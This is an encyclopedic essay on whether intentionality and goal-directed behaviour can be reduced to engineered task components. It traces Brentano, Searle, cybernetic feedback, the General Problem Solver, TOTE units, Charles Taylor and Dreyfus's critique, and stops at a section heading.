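# Whether intentionality and goal-directed behaviour can be reduced to engineered task components

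## What the question asks

A mental state has intentionality when it is about something or directed at something, even something that does not exist. A belief that the kettle is full is about the kettle, and a fear of ghosts is about ghosts. Behaviour is goal-directed when a person, an animal or perhaps a machine selects it because of the outcome it tends to bring about, and adjusts it when circumstances change. Since the 1940s engineers and philosophers have disputed whether either of these can be reduced to a collection of task components. A task component is a part of a task, or the mechanism that performs it, that an engineer can specify, build and test without the rest. Examples are a routine that finds a cup in a camera image and one that closes a gripper around the handle.

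Franz Brentano brought intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874, in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*. To separate the subject matter of psychology from that of physics, he argued that every mental phenomenon includes an object within itself (to judge is to affirm or deny something, and to love is to love something) and that no physical phenomenon does anything similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry identifies three theses in this argument: mental states are directed at things other than themselves, the objects of these states have what Brentano called "intentional inexistence", and all and only mental states have intentionality. Anyone who hopes to build intentionality out of mechanical parts has to reject the claim that only mental states have it.

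Tim Crane argues in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence* that when Brentano used the word "inexistence" in 1874, he meant existence *in* the mental act. Many modern readers take it to mean non-existence, and so assume that Brentano was trying to explain how people can think about things like unicorns. At the time, Brentano believed that science studies only appearances, such as colours and heard sounds. An appearance always exists in the experience of it, so objects that don't exist posed no special problem. They became a problem once he changed his mind and held, by the 1911 edition of his book, that thoughts are about things, which can fail to exist. If one house is larger than another, both houses exist, but if someone thinks of a centaur, only the thinker has to exist. Brentano called thinking "quasi-relational", a label that Crane thinks does little more than draw attention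 to the difficulty.

Aboutness has three features that make it hard to fit among ordinary physical relations. First, a thought can be about something that does not exist. A host making tea can look for the last slice of cake after somebody has eaten it, but she cannot pick it up. Second, a thought can be wrong about its object. She may believe that the milk is fresh when it is sour, but the milk itself is not mistaken about anything. Third, a wish depends on how a person thinks of its object. The host wants to please her sister's friend but has no wish to please the inspector who closed her café, because she does not know that they are the same person. If she spills tea on the friend, she spills it on the inspector, whether or not she knows this.

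In 1957 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm turned these features into tests for sentences. Roughly, a sentence reports an intentional state if it leaves open whether the thing named exists or whether the embedded claim is true, or if swapping one name for another name of the same thing can make it false. The tests work for belief but less well elsewhere. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody can know that Cicero denounced Catiline unless he did, so knowledge does not leave the truth open. Anyone who saw the novelist Romain Gary saw Émile Ajar, whether or not they knew he was the same man, so swapping the names does not make a report of seeing him false. Swapping names can make a sentence about laws of nature false, even though the sentence does not report anyone's thoughts. So the three features describe typical cases of aboutness, and a system would not have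 a mind just because it showed one of them.

Intentionality is a wider notion than intending to act. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) counts beliefs, desires and intentions as intentional states, but not undirected anxiety and depression. Intentions have a special role in producing action, but they are still intentional states because they are about the state of affairs they aim at. The host's intention, for example, is about a guest with a cup of tea, which does not exist yet and may never exist. Elizabeth Anscombe used a shopping list to show how intentions differ from beliefs. A customer shops from a list, while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the customer's list doesn't match what is in his bag, he has bought the wrong things, but if the detective's list doesn't match, she has written down the wrong things. Philosophers call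 this a difference in direction of fit, because a belief is supposed to match the world, whereas a person acts on an intention to make the world match it.

Purpose can also occur without aboutness. Ruth Millikan, in *Naturalizing Intentionality*, observes that a stomach's purpose is to digest food and a protective blink's is to keep out sand. Each can fail, much as a belief can be false, yet neither is about anything. Millikan rejects the reply that these are purposes only by analogy with the designs of minds, because it assumes the point at issue. The reverse possibility, aboutness without intending, has come up in discussions of language models. The philosopher Grindrod has argued that such a model produces words by using a mapping between its internal states and facts outside it, so that its words have intentionality. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects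 that even if this is right, it leaves open whether the model does any of it intentionally, and so gives no ground for crediting the model with mental properties.

### Original and derived intentionality

A street map is about a city because mapmakers and readers take its lines to stand for streets. Its aboutness is derived, meaning that it comes from a designer or interpreter. Original (or intrinsic) intentionality is aboutness that a system has in its own right, and the usual candidate is a person's thought. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Speech acts and intentionality* describes Searle's general theory, on which the meaning of words is derived and rests on the biologically more basic intentionality of the mind and brain. Calling intentionality "original" does not imply that it is non-physical. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which uses a thermometer as its example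 of the derived kind, allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis too.

A thermostat is harder to classify than a map because it acts whether or not anyone reads it. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as the air warms, opens a switch and turns the heating off. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that it is sometimes correct to credit machines, including thermostats, with beliefs, if one does so conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what one knows about a machine's state. Searle replied that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false. He regarded talk of what a thermostat "perceives" as a metaphor that comes easily because our tools are extensions of our purposes.

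Fred Dretske's proposal falls somewhere between the two. He suggested that a device has a degree of intentionality if its state varies by natural law with some condition in the world, without an interpreter having to arrange this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such devices show a trace of the sensitivity to description that thoughts have: a compass indicates where the North Pole is but not where polar bears live, even though they live there. The proposal has difficulty explaining error. A lamp under the thermostat bends the strip as a warm room would, and the lawlike link alone does not settle whether the thermostat is then wrong about the room or right about the air around the strip. The owner's purpose does settle it, which is a reason to call the aboutness derived. Anyone who thinks that the thermostat has aboutness of its own needs another way to settle it.

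Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between original and derived intentionality, because he sees what people call original intentionality as itself a product of natural selection. He instead recommends the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) also drops the distinction, for both brains and silicon, and identifies intentionality with the existence of a certain function that maps contexts to outputs, regardless of the system's history.

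People who write about chatbots disagree partly over how much the meaning of a sentence depends on the speaker. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a speaker needs at least implicit intentions to refer or communicate, for instance to settle which of two readings an ambiguous phrase has. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) denies that even human speakers need them. If the conventions of a language mostly determine what its sentences mean, a chatbot's sentences can have meaning without any such intentions, and derived intentionality is not a deep difference between its meanings and ours. This would still leave open whether the chatbot has thoughts that are about anything.

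### The decomposition claim and the relevance claim

The dispute over reduction involves two claims. The decomposition claim is that human capabilities consist of separable skills, each of which an engineer can program. A related claim, which Hubert Dreyfus attacked in *What Computers Can't Do*, is that human behaviour must be formalizable as a program for a digital computer. The decomposition claim is stronger in one respect, because a single program might reproduce a capability without having parts that anyone could build or test separately.

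According to the relevance claim, a system's state is about a thing if that thing matters to the system's task, and there is nothing more to aboutness than this. The host's thought is about the milk because the milk affects how the host should make the tea. The claim seems natural for milk and cups, but a defender also has to explain which task an idle thought about dinosaurs serves, and how a slice of cake that no longer exists can matter to anything.

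Either claim could be true without the other. Searle says of his desk adding machine that it has calculating capacities and no intentionality. If every human skill were like that, engineers could build the skills one at a time and connect them, and the assembly would still have no thoughts about anything, however much its tasks depended on milk and cups. The decomposition claim would be true and the relevance claim false. (A defender of the relevance claim may answer that the adding machine has no task of its own, only its owner's, so a good deal depends on what makes a task belong to a system.)

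Thoughts could be about whatever matters to the thinker's task even if nobody can divide the performance of that task into parts that work alone. Jaegle (2022) and a co-author make an argument that suggests this possibility. They define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, and hold that an agent's performance will generally not survive a change of context, which may include tools, language and other agents. The disposition therefore belongs to the agent and its context together. If they are right, a skill that passes its test in isolation may not be the skill that the finished system needs. That would count against the decomposition claim but not against the relevance claim.

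### Three strengths of reduction

"Reduce" can mean that the components reproduce the behaviour, that they explain it, or that having a mind consists only of having them. Searle separated these meanings when he discussed a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. Both a human reader and the program could answer that a man who stormed out of a restaurant after his hamburger arrived burnt did not eat it, even though this was not stated in the story. Searle accepted that the program simulated a human ability, but he disputed that it explained how people understand stories and that the machine literally understood them.

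The claims are independent enough to need separate evidence. A machine can match people by a method that no person uses. A theory can explain a process without being an instance of it. Searle remarks that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. Someone could also hold that a given set of components is enough for a mind, but that human minds work in some other way. Making tea for a guest shows what each claim would require. The obvious candidate components are asking what she would like, boiling the water, finding a clean cup, brewing the tea, adding milk if she wants it, and carrying the cup to her.

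Reproducing the behaviour requires a machine that makes tea for a guest about as well as a person does, using parts that engineers built and tested separately. It has to work in unfamiliar kitchens and handle ordinary surprises. The kettle may be broken, so that it has to use a saucepan, the guest may have given up caffeine, or she may have started to cry, in which case the tea should wait. One failure would be weak evidence against the claim that the behaviour can be reduced to components, since a part may be missing. It would be more damaging if every part passed its own test but the assembled machine kept failing whenever circumstances changed, and engineers could repair it only by redesigning the parts around one another. Success by a machine with no separable parts would give the claim little support, because it would show that engineers can produce the behaviour but not that they can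 produce it from components.

The parts explain the behaviour only if they correspond to something in the people who make tea. If finding the cup and brewing the tea are separate mechanisms in a person, practising one should have little effect on the other, and an injury could destroy one and spare the other. People's slips should also follow the boundaries between mechanisms, with whole steps omitted or repeated. Injuries and slips that regularly crossed those boundaries would count against the explanation, as would a model without separate parts that predicted human errors better. A machine that makes flawless tea is weak evidence because the claim is about how people make it.

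The strongest reductive claim is that a machine's thoughts and desires are nothing more than its parts at work. For a machine that makes tea for a guest, this would include thinking of the guest and wanting to please her. The machine would also have to be able to look for cake that somebody has eaten, mistake sour milk for fresh, and want to please a friend without wanting to please the inspector, even if they are the same person. It would have to do all this without relying on a programmer or onlooker to interpret its states. Watching it make tea could not establish the claim, because two people can agree about every movement the machine makes and disagree about whether it had a guest in mind.

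A case in which all the parts are running and the thought is absent would count against the strongest claim, whether the case is actual or coherently imagined. Searle offers one in his Chinese room, where a man follows a program for answering questions in Chinese without understanding any of them. Another kind of counterexample would be two machines with identical parts whose states are about different things because their histories differ. Proponents of teleosemantics, the family of theories that derive content from biological or learned function, take this possibility seriously. Findings about brains might also bear on the claim. Searle regards it as an empirical question whether anything with a different chemistry could produce intentionality, and compares it to asking whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

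## Purpose as feedback and subgoals, 1943–1964

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns that would use tracking data to work out where an aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces a short essay by Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to this project. The three men argued that purpose is a kind of behaviour that some machines already show. Their essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

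*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) credits the philosopher Christian Wolff with coining the word "teleology" in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains the ends, or purposes, of things. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wrote that teleology had fallen into discredit among scientists chiefly because people took it to require a cause that comes later than its effect. They thought scientists had thrown out the useful notion of purpose along with the backward cause, and they offered a definition that needs no such cause.

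### Purpose as the correction of error

Rosenblueth and colleagues study how outside events modify an object (its input) and what changes the object produces in its surroundings (its output), leaving aside its internal structure. They define behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. This definition covers almost everything, so they narrow it through a series of divisions.

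"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) first classifies behaviour by its source of energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy in its output. It is passive if the energy comes from the immediate input, as when someone throws a stone, or stays outside the object, as when a bird soars on the wind. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and otherwise random. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with another object or event. By this definition, a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in its own operation, but some other machines are not. A roulette wheel is designed to move without purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement is not directed to any final condition, and a gun can be fired at random as easily as at a target.

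"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) admits that the phrase "may be interpreted" in its definition of purposeful behaviour is vague, and tries to base purpose on voluntary action. A man who decides to drink a glass of water does not command particular muscles to contract in a particular order. He selects the purpose, and the movements follow. The paper regards the purpose of a voluntary act as a physiological fact rather than an observer's interpretation.

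The next division is the one for which people remember the essay. Engineers use "feedback" broadly for any arrangement that returns some of a machine's output to it as input. In an amplifier the returned signal may simply add to the original one, which is positive feedback. The essay uses the word in a narrower sense: the object's present distance from its goal controls what it does next, so that signals from the goal restrain movements that would otherwise go past it. This is negative feedback, and purposeful behaviour that works this way is what the three call teleological. A snake striking at a frog does not work this way, because the strike is over before any report from its eyes could alter it. (They are not quite consistent here, since they also say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Presumably the snake has to see the frog before it strikes.)

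A machine can steer by correcting its own error, but the steering can fail if the corrections are too large. Suppose a torpedo is heading 10 degrees to one side of its target and at each step turns back by $k$ times its present error. After $n$ steps the error is $10(1-k)^n$ degrees. If $k$ is 0.5, the error shrinks from 10 to 5 to 2.5. If $k$ is 1.5, the torpedo overshoots, but by less each time, with errors of 10, −5 and 2.5. If $k$ is 2.5, the errors are 10, −15 and 22.5, and the torpedo swings further off at every correction.

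Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed that some patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, behave very similarly. Such a patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

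Feedback behaviour may be predictive or not. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, while a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be. The cat's prediction is first-order because it extrapolates only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, since the thrower has to foresee the path of the stone as well, and shooting with a bow and arrow requires a higher order still. The senses limit what an animal can predict. A bloodhound trails by smell, which gives it only spatial information, so it follows without predicting. The three thought it possible that people differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction that their nervous systems allow.

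The essay supports the weakest kind of reduction for a narrow range of behaviour, because engineers could already build machines that home in on a target. The suggestion about the cerebellum goes further, because it concerns how people produce purposeful movement and implies what effects an injury should have. The essay does not argue for the strongest kind. It says that no qualitative difference between organisms and machines had appeared so far, but only in behaviour and methods of study, and it does not discuss what a torpedo's states are about. The torpedo's goal also came from the engineers who designed it to seek ships.

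### Whose goal, and which one

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the American philosopher Richard Taylor went through the essay's definitions one by one. He pointed out that a perfectly static object would count as "behaving" if the things around it moved. The essay also left "correlation" undefined, so he took it in its ordinary sense, as any mutual relationship. This is a very weak requirement. A clock that runs down at midnight has reached a final condition and a definite correlation in time with midnight, yet the essay uses the clock as its example of a machine without a purpose. Taylor also doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. An observer who says that a torpedo's goal is the ship, and not the sea bed where its fragments will come to rest, is relying on knowledge of what navies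 want.

The other criteria in the essay exclude some of the cases that worry critics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes Searle's remark that even water flowing downhill seems to try to reach the bottom by the easiest route. The water is passive by the 1943 criteria, because gravity moves it. So is a pendulum coming to rest, which Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* contrasts with a woodpecker hunting for grubs. Taylor's question about the torpedo is harder to answer this way, because the torpedo meets every criterion in the essay and its goal is still open to dispute.

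In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their earlier paper. They mainly defended their method, holding that people and animals can be studied fruitfully only in ways that also work on machines, and that an observer has to infer a stranger's purpose from behaviour just as he infers a torpedo's. They also complained that Taylor had not said what he took purpose to be. Taylor accepted that this complaint was fair in his rejoinder, which *Philosophy of Science* printed in the same 1950 issue as his criticism and their reply. He proposed that behaviour is purposeful when the agent desires something and behaves in a way that it believes will bring that thing about.

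If Taylor is right, nobody can use purpose to explain aboutness, because purpose already involves a belief and a desire, and both are about something. But he used "belief" very broadly to make his account fit ordinary behaviour. He said that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. If beliefs can be that tacit, someone who holds that a torpedo has a purpose may ask why it does not believe there is a ship ahead. Taylor needs a difference between the man and the torpedo other than conscious thought, since the man had no thought about the chair.

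The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two more precise difficulties in "Thoughts on Teleology" in 1959. One is that the goal may not exist. Negative feedback, as the 1943 essay defines it, needs signals from the goal, but a cat may wait at a mousehole long after the mouse has left. The cat is still waiting for a mouse, even though no mouse is there to send signals or be correlated with the cat.

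The other difficulty is that the same behaviour fits several goals equally well. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but it also keeps a metal strip at a certain curvature and the air around the strip at a certain density. The heating switches off when all three reach the right values, so the pattern of correction doesn't show which of them is the goal. Recent attempts to measure goal-directedness in trained AI systems face the same problem. Scheffler's two difficulties correspond to two features of intentionality. A thought can be about something that doesn't exist, and it can be about a thing under one description but not another. The difficulties therefore suggest that the 1943 definition left out the part of purpose that involves intentionality.

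Defenders of the feedback account can answer the first difficulty by putting the goal inside the machine. *The Things We Do* takes a car's cruise control as its example of a purposeful system. The driver sets a desired speed, and the system compares the car's actual speed with it and adjusts the engine. On a steep hill the car may never reach the desired speed, but the error is still well defined, because the system compares the actual speed with a stored value rather than relying on a signal from some object ahead.

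Another answer relies on tendencies. Bedau describes a view he considers perhaps dominant, that a goal-directed system is one that tends to seek, aim at or maintain some identifiable goal. A cat can tend to catch mice even when no mouse is present. However, a pendulum tends to come to rest, so this view needs another way to exclude pendulums.

The stored value helps less with Scheffler's second difficulty. If the speedometer reads low, the cruise control will hold the car at the wrong speed while its comparison shows no error. The driver will say the cruise control has failed to keep to 100 kilometres an hour, but an engineer could just as well say it has succeeded in keeping the reading at 100. The driver chose the number, and it is about the car's speed because designers and drivers use it that way.

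### The General Problem Solver

A cruise control can correct an error only by speeding the car up or slowing it down. People often have to take steps that bring them no nearer to what they want, such as walking away from the front door to fetch the key. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that could find such steps. Their earlier Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the first 51 theorems in Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, GPS extended similar techniques beyond pure logic and mathematics.

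GPS works by means-ends analysis. It compares a description of the present state with a description of the goal. If they differ, it looks in a table for an operator, an action that tends to reduce that kind of difference. An operator usually has preconditions. If the present state does not meet them, GPS makes meeting them a subgoal and applies the same method to it. It repeats this until it reaches an operator it can use immediately, then goes back and applies the operators whose preconditions are now met.

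A later version of GPS solved the following puzzle, slightly simplified here, which illustrates the method. A monkey is by the door, a box is by the window, and some bananas hang out of reach in the middle of the room. The goal is for the monkey to have the bananas. Four operators allow the monkey to walk somewhere if it is on the floor, push the box somewhere if it is on the floor beside the box, climb the box if it is beside it, and grab the bananas if it is on the box and the box is underneath them.

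1. GPS compares the present state with the goal. The monkey does not have the bananas, and the operator that reduces this difference is to grab them.
2. Grabbing has two preconditions, and the state meets neither: the box is in the wrong place and the monkey is not on it. GPS takes the more difficult difference first, which is the position of the box, and selects pushing.
3. To push the box the monkey has to be beside it. This becomes a subgoal. The difference is now one of the monkey's position, and walking reduces it.
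4. The monkey is on the floor, so GPS can apply walking straight away. The monkey is now by the window.
5. GPS returns to pushing and can now apply it. The box and the monkey are under the bananas.
6. GPS returns to grabbing. One precondition is still unmet, because the monkey is on the floor. Climbing reduces that difference, and the monkey is already beside the box, so it climbs.
7. The state now meets both preconditions. The monkey grabs the bananas, GPS finds no difference between the state and the goal, and it stops.

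The solution is to walk, push, climb and then grab, although GPS selected the grab first. The order in which it addresses differences matters. If it had dealt with the monkey's height before the position of the box, the monkey would have climbed the box while it was still by the window, and then had to come down again to push it.

GPS resembles the torpedo in that a difference from the goal determines what happens next. But GPS compares descriptions, and it can try out a sequence of steps before anyone acts on them. It can easily accommodate Scheffler's missing goal. For example, it can search for a proof of a formula that has no proof, because the search requires only a description of the proof.

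GPS also gave the decomposition claim some support. It kept the general method separate from the information about each task, so the same method could be used on different puzzles. But it relied heavily on that information, and a person had to supply the goal, the operators with their preconditions, the kinds of difference, the table connecting differences to operators, and the order of difficulty. In the monkey puzzle, for example, someone had already decided that the box's position matters and its colour doesn't. How a machine might make such decisions itself became a separate problem after 1969.

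Newell and Simon wanted to explain human thinking as well as match its results. They asked students to think aloud while solving logic problems, and in 1961 they published a comparison between one student's words and the steps the program GPS took on the same problem. The two agreed closely for long stretches, but at one point the student went back and said he should have applied a rule differently, and GPS did nothing equivalent. The comparison is better evidence about human thinking than a solved puzzle would be, but it covers only formal logic, where people work from written rules. It provides little evidence about everyday activities such as looking after a guest.

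Nobody showed that GPS wanted anything. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that researchers misled themselves by giving parts of their programs names like "goal" and "understand", and he thought that GPS should have had a duller name. Renaming the parts is one way to test his complaint. If a programmer replaces "bananas" with "G17" and "monkey" with "G4" throughout, the program runs exactly as before, but a reader can no longer tell that it has anything to do with fruit. Readers could tell what the states were about because they already knew what the original words meant. A defender of the relevance claim may reply that if a program had a real monkey's eyes and hands, its states would be about bananas whatever the programmer called them. That may be right, but it doesn't apply to GPS, which had neither.

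### Test, operate, test, exit

GPS solves a problem and then stops. A psychologist also needs to explain how someone carries out a plan while circumstances change. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed a unit of behaviour for this purpose, to replace the reflex arc, in which a stimulus triggers a response. The unit begins by testing whether some condition holds. If it does not, the person operates on the world and tests again. Once the condition holds, the unit ends and control passes to whatever comes next. They called the unit a TOTE, for test, operate, test, exit.

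Their example is a man hammering a nail. He tests whether the head is flush with the wood, hammers if it sticks up, then tests again, and stops when it is flush. Hammering itself consists of two smaller units. In one he tests whether the hammer is up and lifts it if it is down, and in the other he tests whether it is down and strikes if it is up. If the nail needs two blows, he sees that it sticks up, lifts and strikes, sees that it still sticks up, lifts and strikes again, and stops when he sees that it is flush.

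So the operating phase of one unit can consist of other units, to any depth. Hammering the nail might be part of hanging a picture, which might be part of getting a room ready for a visitor. Miller and his colleagues used the word "Plan" for any such hierarchy that controls the order in which a person does things, and compared it to a computer program.

The hammering unit has the direction of fit of an intention, because when the nail fails the test, the man hammers it rather than changing the test. A thermostat has the same direction of fit, so this can't be enough to make something an intention. Miller and his colleagues defined an intention as the unfinished part of a Plan that is already under way. By that definition, if a washing machine's program counts as a Plan, a machine halfway through its cycle intends to spin the clothes. They could restrict the definition to living things, but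 then being alive would have to contribute something that the structure of the Plan does not.

The TOTE shows clearly what explaining behaviour by components would involve. It specifies where the parts begin and end, and it predicts that people will check their work between parts. But its description of hammering is incomplete in a way that matters for the decomposition claim. If the nail bends, its head will never be flush, and someone who followed the unit exactly would hammer forever. An engineer can add a test for bent nails and another for a splitting board. But a visitor may also arrive early and find the noise unbearable, which is a reason to stop that has nothing to do with nails or boards. It is an open question whether the list of additional tests ever ends, and whether people have anything like such a list in mind.

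Miller and his colleagues also considered where goals come from. In their account, a small unit gets its goal from the larger unit that contains it, so a man wants the nail flush because he wants the picture up. This does not explain the goal at the top of the hierarchy. They said that people execute Plans because they are alive, and that anyone who is behaving at all must be executing some Plan. The question was therefore why a person executes one Plan and not another. They appealed to the values that form part of a person's knowledge of the world, but they proposed no mechanism for having values that was comparable to the one they gave for hammering.

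### Charles Taylor's argument for irreducible purpose

The philosopher Charles Taylor (no relation to Richard Taylor) argued in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) that explanation by purpose might be basic. On his account, a teleological explanation says that a behaviour occurred because the system and its surroundings were in a state in which that behaviour was required for a goal. An observer can find out whether a cat has to go round a wall to reach a mouse, and whether it then does so, without supposing that the future acts on the cat or that a hidden force inside it does.

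A teleological explanation drops the requirement that a cause and its effect can each be described without mentioning the other. A mechanical law connects a stimulus to a movement, and a scientist can identify both without knowing the goal. In a teleological law, the condition is that the movement is required for the goal. Taylor thought that experience had to decide which kind of law is basic for animals and people, and he spent much of the book arguing that behaviourist psychologists had failed to supply mechanical laws. Some of the evidence against them came from a maze experiment that D. A. Macfarlane published in 1930. Rats that had learned to swim through the maze could still find their way when he put in a floor and they had to walk. Their movements were now different, so they had not simply learned a chain of swimming movements, but each turn was still required to reach the food.

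The physiologist Denis Noble published the most effective reply in 1967. Suppose it is a true teleological law that the cat always does whatever is required to reach the mouse. Which movement is required depends on where the cat, the mouse and the walls are, and a scientist can describe that arrangement without mentioning any goal. So whenever "movement B was required for goal G" explains what the cat did, it is also true that in an arrangement of just this kind the cat does B. This non-teleological correlation holds wherever the teleological law does, so the cat's behaviour alone cannot show that the teleological law is the basic one.

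Taylor answered that he had never denied that such correlations exist. He argued that there are indefinitely many of them, united only by the fact that each movement is required for the goal, so the goal still explains the behaviour. This is a strong answer to a mechanist who can offer only a list of correlations, but engineers can explain the torpedo's behaviour by its guidance circuit, which accounts for every item on the list and for the cases where the teleological law fails. If a decoy makes a noise like a ship's engine, the torpedo turns towards the decoy, although hitting the ship requires no such turn. We can predict this turn from the circuit but not from the law. The purposive explanation is therefore convenient but not basic for the torpedo, and Noble's reply shows why watching a cat or a person from outside could never rule out that the same is true of them.

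Taylor can account for a person's response to the decoy. People do what they take to be required for their goals, so his explanation predicts that a sailor who mistakes the noise for a ship will steer towards it. This fits the rest of his book, which treats people as directing their actions under their own descriptions. But the explanation now relies on what the sailor believes and no longer on what the situation requires. For people, Taylor's case against replacement therefore depends on whether a mechanical account can explain what makes a state of the sailor's brain a belief about a ship when there is no ship.

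## Dreyfus's case that skills have no context-free parts, 1965–1986

GPS could get the monkey to the bananas only because a person had already decided what mattered in the room. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that deciding what matters was the intelligent part of solving a problem, and that programmers had no way to write it down. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation, recruited him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate its work on artificial intelligence. Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus compared researchers like Simon to alchemists who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. The New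 York Review of Books highlighted his rejection of the principle that getting from simple tasks to complex ones only takes more of the same.

### What people do instead of searching

Newell and Simon had recorded a chess player thinking aloud. The player first noticed that his opponent's rook had no defender. He then worked out that he could push a pawn and, if the bishop retreated, give check with his queen and take the rook. Dreyfus called noticing the rook "zeroing in" and working through the moves "counting out". Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a person considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move, so Dreyfus thought the player could not have found the rook by checking possibilities one by one.

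Dreyfus's explanation was fringe consciousness, an idea he took from William James. People are marginally aware of many things they are not attending to, such as a ticking clock they notice only when it stops. The front of a familiar house looks thicker than a façade because the viewer is dimly aware of the rooms behind it. Dreyfus thought that pieces all over the board similarly make one area look promising or dangerous to a chess player, who never considers them one by one.

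Dreyfus also asked why a player who could count out moves unconsciously would ever switch to doing it consciously. If the unconscious search was fast and accurate, it could continue until it found the best move, and if it was poor, a slow conscious version would be no improvement. Dreyfus assumed that both stages do the same job, but a mechanism could use a quick, rough method to decide where to look and a slow, exact one to check what it finds. His example of the rook is also weak, since a short routine can count the defenders of every piece on the board. The player's feeling that his opponent "looks weak over here" is a better example, because nobody had managed to say what that feeling depends on.

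Tolerance of ambiguity is the ability to make a meaning as precise as the situation requires and no more. "Stand near me" may mean within arm's reach when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, and a mile away when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos, yet neither listener needs a definition of "near". Dreyfus borrowed a harder case from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation. In a story about Little John, who finally finds the toy box he has been looking for, we read "The box was in the pen." Readers know that the pen is a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning except by a trick that would fail on the next example.

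Dreyfus's argument about danger in chess bears most directly on task components. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program calculated the value of each exchange of pieces on the assumption that it had no indirect consequences, such as a pin, which allowed them to write the calculation as a separate routine. But whether a piece is in danger depends on who is ahead, who has the initiative and whether a capture would allow a forced mate, and some of these depend on which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus concluded that a programmer had to choose between isolating the factors, which makes the program play crudely, and letting each depend on the others, which makes the evaluation circular.

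Mutual dependence does not always defeat a program, however. In 1972 David Waltz, a student at MIT, wrote one that interpreted line drawings of blocks. What each corner in such a drawing represents depends on what the neighbouring corners represent. The program listed every possible reading of each corner, removed any reading that was incompatible with all the remaining readings of a neighbouring corner, and repeated this until nothing changed. Often only one reading of the whole drawing was left. The program left corners ambiguous until the context settled how to read them, much as Dreyfus said people do. But it could do this because the possible readings of a corner can be completely listed, and Dreyfus denied that this is true of everyday situations.

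### The four assumptions

The 1965 paper attributed to the field a single assumption, that all thinking consists of simple, determinate operations. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus divided it into four:

- The biological assumption is that the brain processes information in discrete operations, using some equivalent of on/off switches.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind works on bits of information according to formal rules.
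- The epistemological assumption is that people can formalize all knowledge, so that whatever anyone understands can be put into logical relations.
- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of facts that are logically independent of one another, and that a programmer can describe everything relevant to intelligent behaviour in elements that do not depend on the situation.

Against the biological assumption, Dreyfus cited evidence that nerve cells combine signals in graded amounts. He added that even a digital brain might be a network of randomly connected cells, with no program like GPS in it. Against the psychological assumption, he used Newell and Simon's own comparison of GPS with a student, where they noted five exceptions. He asked what people would have thought if Galileo had announced a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects.

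These two assumptions are about how people work, so an engineer could give up both and still hope to build a skilled machine by falling back on the epistemological assumption. Dreyfus illustrated this assumption with an example from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. To keep her balance, a cyclist steers along a series of curves, and for a given angle of lean the sharpness of each curve is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. She does not follow this rule, and most cyclists have never heard of it, but an engineer could use it to build a machine that rides a bicycle.

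The decomposition claim depends on the last two assumptions. To build a component separately, an engineer has to write down what it should do, so the relevant knowledge must be formalizable. The component's inputs must also mean the same thing whatever is happening elsewhere. If "in danger" or "near" has no fixed meaning outside a situation, an engineer cannot specify in advance what a routine for detecting danger or nearness should detect. Dreyfus added that a program that used the context to fix such meanings would need a wider context to recognise the first, and so on without end.

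### Papert's reply and the chess match

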